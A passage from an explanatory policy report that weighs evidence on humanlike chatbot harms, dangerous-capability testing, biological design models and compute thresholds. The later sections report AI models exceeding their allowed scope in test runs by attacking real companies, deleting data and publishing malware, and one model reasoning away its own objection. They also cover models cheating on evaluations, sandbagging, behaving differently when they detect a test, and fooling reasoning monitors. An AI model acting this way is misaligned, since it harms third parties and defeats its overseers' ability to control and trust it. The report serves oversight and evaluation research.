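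The warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues treated wanting the AI more while liking it less as a sign of dependence, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed it. If the users of the warm version also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, there was one more for every 11. The pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of these people would have developed a serious problem.

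Discussing emotional subjects instead of politics raised people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the model's warmth, and slightly worsened their emotional health. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although New York's companion law covers only systems with such a memory.

People's attachment to the model peaked when its warmth was halfway between the default and the warmest setting, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the default to that peak. A law that covered only the most humanlike systems would therefore miss the ones to which people become most attached. It might also miss general assistants such as ChatGPT. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the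 year before the trial, and most of them had used general assistants.

A companion chatbot may not be more habit-forming than other pastimes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either chatted with a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on social health, and its users reported a growing desire to connect with other people. Its effects seemed to depend on how human each person found it, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign that perception. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial of this design with 183 people and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the trial ended.

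The same work describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals. These tactics kept people engaged longer. An app could stop using them and still sound just as human, so a rule against them would address dependence without restricting how human the app sounds.

Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and surveyed them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the study didn't assign anyone to use the app. An illness or a divorce could have led someone to use the app more, see people less, and feel worse.

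### Warm models and false beliefs

A warm manner could also do harm by making a model's answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten answers and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

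On average, the warm models were 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to echo users' opinions sycophancy.

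The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, the range quoted in the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues. The average increases on the four tests were smaller, from 4.9 to 8.6 points. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who ran only standard tests could easily have missed the problem.

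Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. This suggests that warmth caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same collection, once with ChatGPT's original answers and once with warm ones. Training on the original answers did at least as much damage overall. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set. DeepSeek-R1's trivia score fell by 14 points with the original answers and by 5 with the warm ones. They mainly blame the mismatch between long training conversations and short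 test questions.

The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which may have caused enough general damage to hide an effect of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold answers weren't neutral, and training a model to be direct may have offset some of the damage from retraining.

Shi and colleagues' results don't rule out harm from warmth either. They also trained the models on a smaller set of examples that better matched the tests. Training on warm answers left Llama's scores for trivia and misconceptions unchanged, but cut its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 50% to 27%. Training on answers in a tone suited to each subject cut it only to 42%. The other two models also scored lower after training on warm answers than on answers with a suitable tone. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the exact figures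 are uncertain.

Developers can probably avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes from making a model warm. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotions and direct about facts, it got its best trivia score across the eight sets of instructions they tried. An examiner therefore can't judge accuracy well from a warm manner without knowing how the developer produced it. Sycophancy remained very common under all eight sets of instructions, so a plain manner doesn't guarantee that a model isn't sycophantic.

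### What persuades people

A chatbot might change people's minds because it seems like a friend or because it has good arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with the opinions of people who had no persuasive conversation.

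| Change to the model or conversation | Additional shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the replies that another model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

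Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, often mattered more than size. Selecting replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The model was most persuasive when instructed to give people information. Under those instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few strategies, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate,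 so part of what persuaded people was false.

By contrast, a strategy based on human connection persuaded people less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The strategy was deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgement and exchange personal stories.

The experiments didn't directly vary how humanlike the chatbot's manner was, so they can't rule out that it has an effect. GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, but that could be because a chatbot can answer each person's objections, which it could also do in a flat tone. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

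AI persuaded people more effectively than humans did in two studies, which suggests that seeming human isn't the key to persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models shifted opinions on immigration by an average of 0.203 scale points, while a human advocate on video shifted them by 0.135. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the video lasted a minute at most and wasn't interactive. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was also more persuasive than prepared, well-motivated experts in conversation. Those conversations were in text, so neither side had the benefit of a face or a voice, though other research that the paper cites found that video adds little to political messages.

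*AI out-persuades expert humans* reports that, in research so far, labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. Disclosure laws can therefore stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person without protecting them from its arguments. A rule against political manipulation would be better aimed at false claims and training for persuasion than at a friendly voice.

### Cloned voices

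Voice-cloning fraud depends directly on resemblance. Software learns to imitate a particular person's voice from a recording, and a fraudster uses the cloned voice to call that person's parents and ask for money. The software doesn't have to be able to converse, because the fraudster can type the words.

In Jones and Bergen's test, GPT-4.5 had to pass for any human at all, whereas a voice clone has to pass for one particular person to someone who knows the voice. But the fraudster may be helped by a poor line or a frightened parent, and nobody has warned the parent to listen for a machine. An experiment that asks people to tell real recordings from fake ones makes them more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary phone call.

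A voice clone can do harm even if it fools few people. Software that places calls makes it easy for a fraudster to ring 1,000 parents. If the clone fools 2% of them, the fraudster has 20 victims.

Companion laws wouldn't cover a voice-cloning tool that only turns text into speech, because nobody has a relationship with it. A duty to disclose wouldn't stop a fraudster, who already plans to break the law. The tool's maker is a better target, and a law could require the maker to check that people have agreed to have their voices copied. That duty would apply to tools that can imitate a specific person, but not to tools that can only produce an invented voice, even a warm one.

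### Lawsuits over suicides

The most serious harm that people have blamed on humanlike chatbots is suicide. Several families have sued, but no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records for a wellness app.

The most important ruling came in a case that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app wasn't a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

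In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a finding on whether the app had caused the death. Three other families' cases against Character Technologies also ended that month after settlements. The company had filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October.

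Newer cases concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June, and at least six other states followed on 14 October. All of these are allegations, and Moen found no ruling in any of the states' cases.

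These lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or whether a humanlike manner is what makes the difference.

### Why rare harms are hard to measure

Trials are too small and too short to detect rare deaths. Suppose a chatbot raised its users' yearly risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000. Among 100 million users, this would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year. In a four-week trial of 2,028 people, the expected number of extra deaths would be 2,028 × (4/52) / 100,000, or about 0.0016. Researchers would have to run the trial more than 600 times to expect one. Even then they might miss the effect, because an ethical trial must monitor participants' welfare throughout, as Kirk and colleagues did, and this monitoring could prevent deaths.

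Individual cases include the deaths that trials can't detect, but they have no comparison group. If 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide in a typical year, 10,000 of those 100 million users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have confided in it, especially if people in distress are more likely to seek out a chatbot. The 1,000 deaths that the chatbot caused would be mixed in with these 10,000, and nobody could tell from a count of lawsuits how many it had caused.

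A transcript can still show that a chatbot agreed with a dangerous belief or failed to direct someone to help, which is a reason to fix the chatbot whatever its effect on the overall death rate. But it can't show what the person would have done otherwise. Neither can a settlement, because companies also settle to avoid legal costs, publicity or the risk of losing.

From July 2027, California will require reports on crisis referrals, but these will provide only a count, with no comparison between groups of users. Companies could produce better evidence by changing a chatbot's manner for some users before others and comparing how often each group shows signs of crisis. With 50 million people in each group, they could detect an increase of even 1 in 100,000.

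### How much each harm rises

The table gives the best estimate for each harm and the main reason to be cautious about it.

| Harm | Effect of a more humanlike manner | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking software for a person | 37 percentage points more often | One persona, in five-minute text conversations |
| Attachment | 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations, out of 100; signs of dependence in one more person per 23 | Four weeks of short conversations |
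| Worse emotional health or loneliness | No measurable average change | Vulnerable users may differ from the average |
| Misplaced trust | No measurable average change | Casual subjects only |
| Wrong answers | About 7 points more often, or 11 to 12 with sad or mistaken users | The cause is disputed |
| Political persuasion | Unknown, but facts and post-training have clear effects | No experiment isolated manner |
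| Suicide | Unknown | Trials are too small, and lawsuits have no comparison group |

Deception about identity rises most clearly with a humanlike manner. The effect on attachment is modest for each person but could be large in total. If the one-in-23 rate held for an app with 20 million users, about 870,000 more people would show signs of dependence than if the app were cold and formal. If 1% of them then suffered serious harm, that would be 8,700 people.

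## Tests of dangerous capabilities, in chatbots and in specialised models

Testers can check directly whether a model can break into a company's network or help a novice make a weapon. A conversation with the model reveals little about either ability. Of the five kinds of trigger, a dangerous-capability evaluation comes closest to measuring the hazard itself. In principle, it works as well for a DNA model as for a chatbot, provided someone designs and runs a suitable test.

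### From a feared harm to a threshold

An evaluation starts with a harm, such as a biological weapons attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes what usually happens next. Developers and outside specialists work out how the harm could come about, which they call threat modelling. They break the scenario into steps, ask which steps currently stop people, and test whether the model removes those obstacles. Then they compare the result with a threshold they set in advance.

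The tests vary a lot in cost and in how much they can prove.

| Assessment | What testers do | What a reassuring result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's scores with those of a model already judged safe enough | The new model is probably no more dangerous than the old one |
| Bottleneck | Test for a skill whose absence, in experts' view, holds attackers back | An obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model |
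| Threat simulation | Simulate a large part of an attack, often with and without the model | The model doesn't make the attack much easier |

Developers can often clear a weak model with the cheap comparison at the top. A model near the frontier may need all three.

Testers call the difference a model makes to people's success rate "uplift". In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and half of them are allowed to use the model. Of the 50 without the model, 5 succeed (10%), compared with 15 of the 50 who have it (30%). The uplift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 35. The result would exceed a threshold of 15 points set by the developer, but the true uplift could easily be lower than that. With the same success rates but only 10 people in each group, the interval would run from about −14 to 54, which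 is too wide to show whether the model helped.

### What companies and the EU do with the results

Several large developers have published safety frameworks that list the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. One example in the Frontier Model Forum's overview is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some frameworks specify the safeguards that a model with such an ability needs. Others require the model to be assessed again with safeguards in place, to determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

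The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well. The safeguards might include filters for dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model and better protection against theft.

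The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a similar structure. Companies can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its safety chapter names four risks: weapons of the kinds listed above, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Signatories define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, evaluate their models, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards or hold the model back. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

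Only the risk of manipulation has much to do with a humanlike manner, and even there, facts and post-training affect persuasion more clearly. But the code leaves a gap in biology because it covers general-purpose models, so a specialised model like Evo 2 probably falls outside it, regardless of its test results.

### What was new about Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known use of this trigger so far was a company's voluntary decision. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations, including a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, they used the model to secure their own software. One of the main reasons for the restriction was the model's skill at developing exploits, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability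 to develop exploits*. An exploit uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner doesn't want.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

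Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some sceptics had been looking at results from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that organisations received in April was much stronger. On several of the tests, both models also scored too close to the maximum for a large difference between them to show up.

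The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, came to a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation reports continued improvement on single hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer mistaken reports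 and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

The test therefore correctly flagged the model for one of the two skills Anthropic had advertised. A company that restricts its own model gives defenders some time, but it can't stop other developers from releasing a similar one. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer.

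### Tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found. The tests give a model a fictional target and ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment gave them access. A later search found a fourth incident.

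| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one; downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding in its reasoning that everything was simulated |
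| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had been unable to abort its task |

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in the first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to conclude that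 the surroundings were real. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue.

The internal model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do it on the real internet.

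In a separate incident, the UK's AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in cases where it stated, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

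Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, but the harm in these incidents came from what the models tended to do while pursuing a task. According to Anthropic's July account, the three models used basic methods and exploited no complex flaws, so a threshold set at the level of elite hackers might have missed them. A rule meant to prevent such accidents would have to require testers to assess behaviour as well as ability, and to isolate the models properly.

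### Whether the models' manner gave any warning

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model. Its less capable predecessors were too, and a user could chat with any of them. The April version of Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than the early version, but nothing in the published assessments suggests that it sounded more human. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, by contrast, a new persona changed how human GPT-4.5 seemed without changing what it could do.

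Removing a model's safeguards also makes it more dangerous without making it any more or less friendly, so anyone judging it by its manner would miss the change. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters that block hacking in its released models. Those filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth.

A humanlike manner could mislead people who look for warnings in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, as a conscientious person might, but it then argued against its own objection and dropped it. Anthropic later tried out automated monitors that review a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They missed this incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. New monitors that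 can block a model's actions as it works caught such behaviour reliably.

### Models that design molecules and genomes

Some specialised models have no humanlike manner to judge. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Fabio Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. For a conference on threats from new technology, its researchers used one of their models to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 that met their cut-off. These included the nerve agent VX and many new molecules, some of which the model predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so those predictions remain untested. The case shows how closely a useful ability can resemble a harmful one, since a program that helps chemists avoid poisons has to be able to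 identify them.

In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues went further by making real viruses that they had designed with Evo models, as they describe in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Mixtures of the new viruses killed strains of E. coli that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on. This approach may help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The work also shows that a model can write an entire working genome, although these genomes belonged to tiny viruses that infect only bacteria. It doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a human virus, and Evo 2's training data excluded those.

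A third line of work concerns companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen orders by comparing the requested sequences with those of known dangerous proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used protein design models to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on a computer. Screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and after updates the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

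It is harder to say how many biological models are dangerous. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 57 leading tools by their potential for misuse. It placed 13 (23%) in the highest category, and 8 of those 13 were fully open for anyone to download. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues cites another survey, of 375 biological tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

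These ratings rest on expert judgement rather than on trials of what people can do with the tools. Taken at face value, they suggest that "trained on biological data" would be a poor trigger for heavy regulatory duties, since even among the leading tools it would correctly flag 13 and wrongly flag 44. A trigger based on humanlike manner would flag none of the 13 unless they conversed with users.

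The usual chatbot tests wouldn't detect dangerous capabilities in a specialised model like Evo 2 either. One benchmark on the Frontier Model Forum's list consists of questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Evo 2 would fail it because it can't read the questions, and a careless examiner might take the score as proof of safety. Testing such a model requires examining the sequences it produces. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, instead tried to cover biological models by setting a lower compute threshold for them.

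### How far laboratories and screening limit the harm

Defenders of open biological models reply that a design can't hurt anyone unless somebody gets the materials, does difficult laboratory work and avoids being caught. The evidence so far supports this reply. Urbina's team worked only on computers, and of the nearly 300 viral genomes that Stanford's specialists synthesised, only 16 (about 5%) produced working viruses. Hie argues that existing pathogens may also be easier to obtain than new ones.

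How much a design model helps an attacker depends on which step limits the attacker. In a hypothetical four-step project, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three steps and a 2% chance of completing the last, laboratory work. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.25%. A model that raises the first three chances to 90% increases the total to about 1.5%, which is nearly six times as high but still small. A model that raises only the last chance, to 50%, increases the total to 6.25%. Using both models would increase it to about 36%.

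The reply is less convincing for the last figure, because general-purpose models are beginning to help with the steps that require skill. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. It finds that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is well beyond PhD level and that AI agents are becoming more useful for assisting with biological design, or even automating parts of it, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such knowledge isn't the same as practical laboratory skill. Still, someone could use a chatbot to operate a design model they don't understand, and testing either one alone would miss what the two can do together.

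The reply also applies better to novices, who lack laboratory skills, than to trained scientists or state programmes, which already have them. For these more skilled attackers, the design might be the hard part. Company thresholds that refer to people with basic technical backgrounds don't cover them.

Screening DNA orders doesn't require identifying the dangerous model first. It can stop a harmful order whether the customer used Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook. But not every supplier screens, and design models can weaken the screening, so tests of the models are still needed too.

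### What a test can miss

A low score shows only that the testers didn't get the model to do the task. They might succeed with better instructions, extra tools, more attempts or further training. Using such methods to get the most out of a model is called elicitation. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy warned that specialists didn't yet understand how much these methods would improve a model's performance. It also wanted tests that could show that a model was dangerous. Most tests could at best show that it wasn't, because a model might pass a biology exam without being much use to an attacker.

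Scores can also be too high. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test to get the answer may appear to have a skill it lacks, though the cheating can itself be worrying.

Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

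A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so the results justify bigger studies but are not reliable estimates.

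*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The models seem to have failed partly because they guessed the purpose wrongly. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by slightly lowering every model's score.

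These studies concern behaviour. In tests of ability, the worry is that a model will deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to detect when it suspects a test but doesn't write that down. The problem is likely to grow, because several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A narrow DNA model such as Evo 2 is unlikely to work out that it is being tested, so it may be easier to assess accurately than a chatbot, once someone has built the right test.

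### Who runs the tests, and at what cost

Good tests are expensive. Trials with people need dozens of volunteers, a safe version of the task, and experts to design and mark it. To make sure it had found every serious incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. After its own incident, the UK's AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A large developer can afford this, but a university group that releases a protein model often can't, so a law that required such tests of everyone would need to provide funding for some of them or start with a cheap screening test.

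Developers usually assess their own models. They choose which harms to consider, design or commission the tests, set the thresholds and decide what a result means. This can lead them to understate the danger, since a company may want to release a product quickly, or to overstate it, since the company may want to advertise how powerful the product is. The Frontier Model Forum suggests some separation between the teams that build models and those that assess them, which helps, although both teams still work for the same company.

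Outside testers often get access to models too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says they have usually received the final version shortly before release, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo Research would benefit from this change because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing still holds. Anthropic has given METR wide access to records and staff to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic reversed its own account of them between July and September, and the first version was noticeably kinder to its models, which is a good argument for giving outsiders this access.

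Tests can cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release checks. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one, which should catch another model with the same fault but might not catch one with a different fault. A trigger based on broad ability has an advantage over a list of tests here, because a system that matches people at almost everything probably has some dangerous skills that nobody has thought to test for.

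### People as the yardstick for each task

Tests of dangerous capabilities also compare models with humans. AISI grades its hacking challenges from "technical non-expert" through "apprentice" and "practitioner" to "expert". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted tests to compare models with professionals or novices, depending on the threat.

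These comparisons avoid much of the trouble with the term "human-level" in the superintelligence bills, because they specify a task and a group of people. System B, the hypothetical virus specialist, would fail a general test of human-level ability but stand out in a comparison with virologists. The Sanders–Casar bill's list of precursor traits would need such tests before anyone could apply it consistently.

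Comparing a model with humans can mislead even on a single task. On a set of PhD-level science questions, experts scored about 70% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 88%, according to figures that Open Philanthropy collected in early 2025. o3 was better than the experts at answering those questions, but the scores don't measure how well it could run a laboratory. Evo 2's task has no human baseline, so a useful test has to compare what a laboratory can make with and without the model.

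## What training compute does and does not reveal about danger

A developer can work out how much computing power a model will need before training begins, but most tests of dangerous capabilities need a finished or nearly finished model. Lawmakers who want to act before release therefore have good reason to look at compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Officials can count chips and trace their buyers, but people can share an algorithm by email.

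Large training runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold exempts small developers. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, a training run achieves 40% of that, and the chip costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, so no developer would reach either amount of compute by accident.

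Training compute indicates danger only indirectly. Language models have generally become better at many tasks as developers have trained them with more compute, and a model that is good at many tasks is more likely to have a dangerous skill. Compute is therefore a rough sign of broad ability, but it has almost nothing to do with how humanlike a model seems, which a developer can change without further training.

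### How to count the operations

A common rule of thumb for language models is that training compute equals 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. To predict a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

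Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9 trillion DNA letters | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Hypothetical model | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 |
| The same model with more text | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 |
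| Hypothetical frontier model | 500 billion | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The second and third models would be nearly impossible to tell apart in use, but only the third exceeds the EU's threshold. Any numerical limit has this problem. A developer who wants to stay below it can stop training slightly early and lose very little.

Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as the 100-billion-parameter model in the table.

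### What the law requires above each threshold

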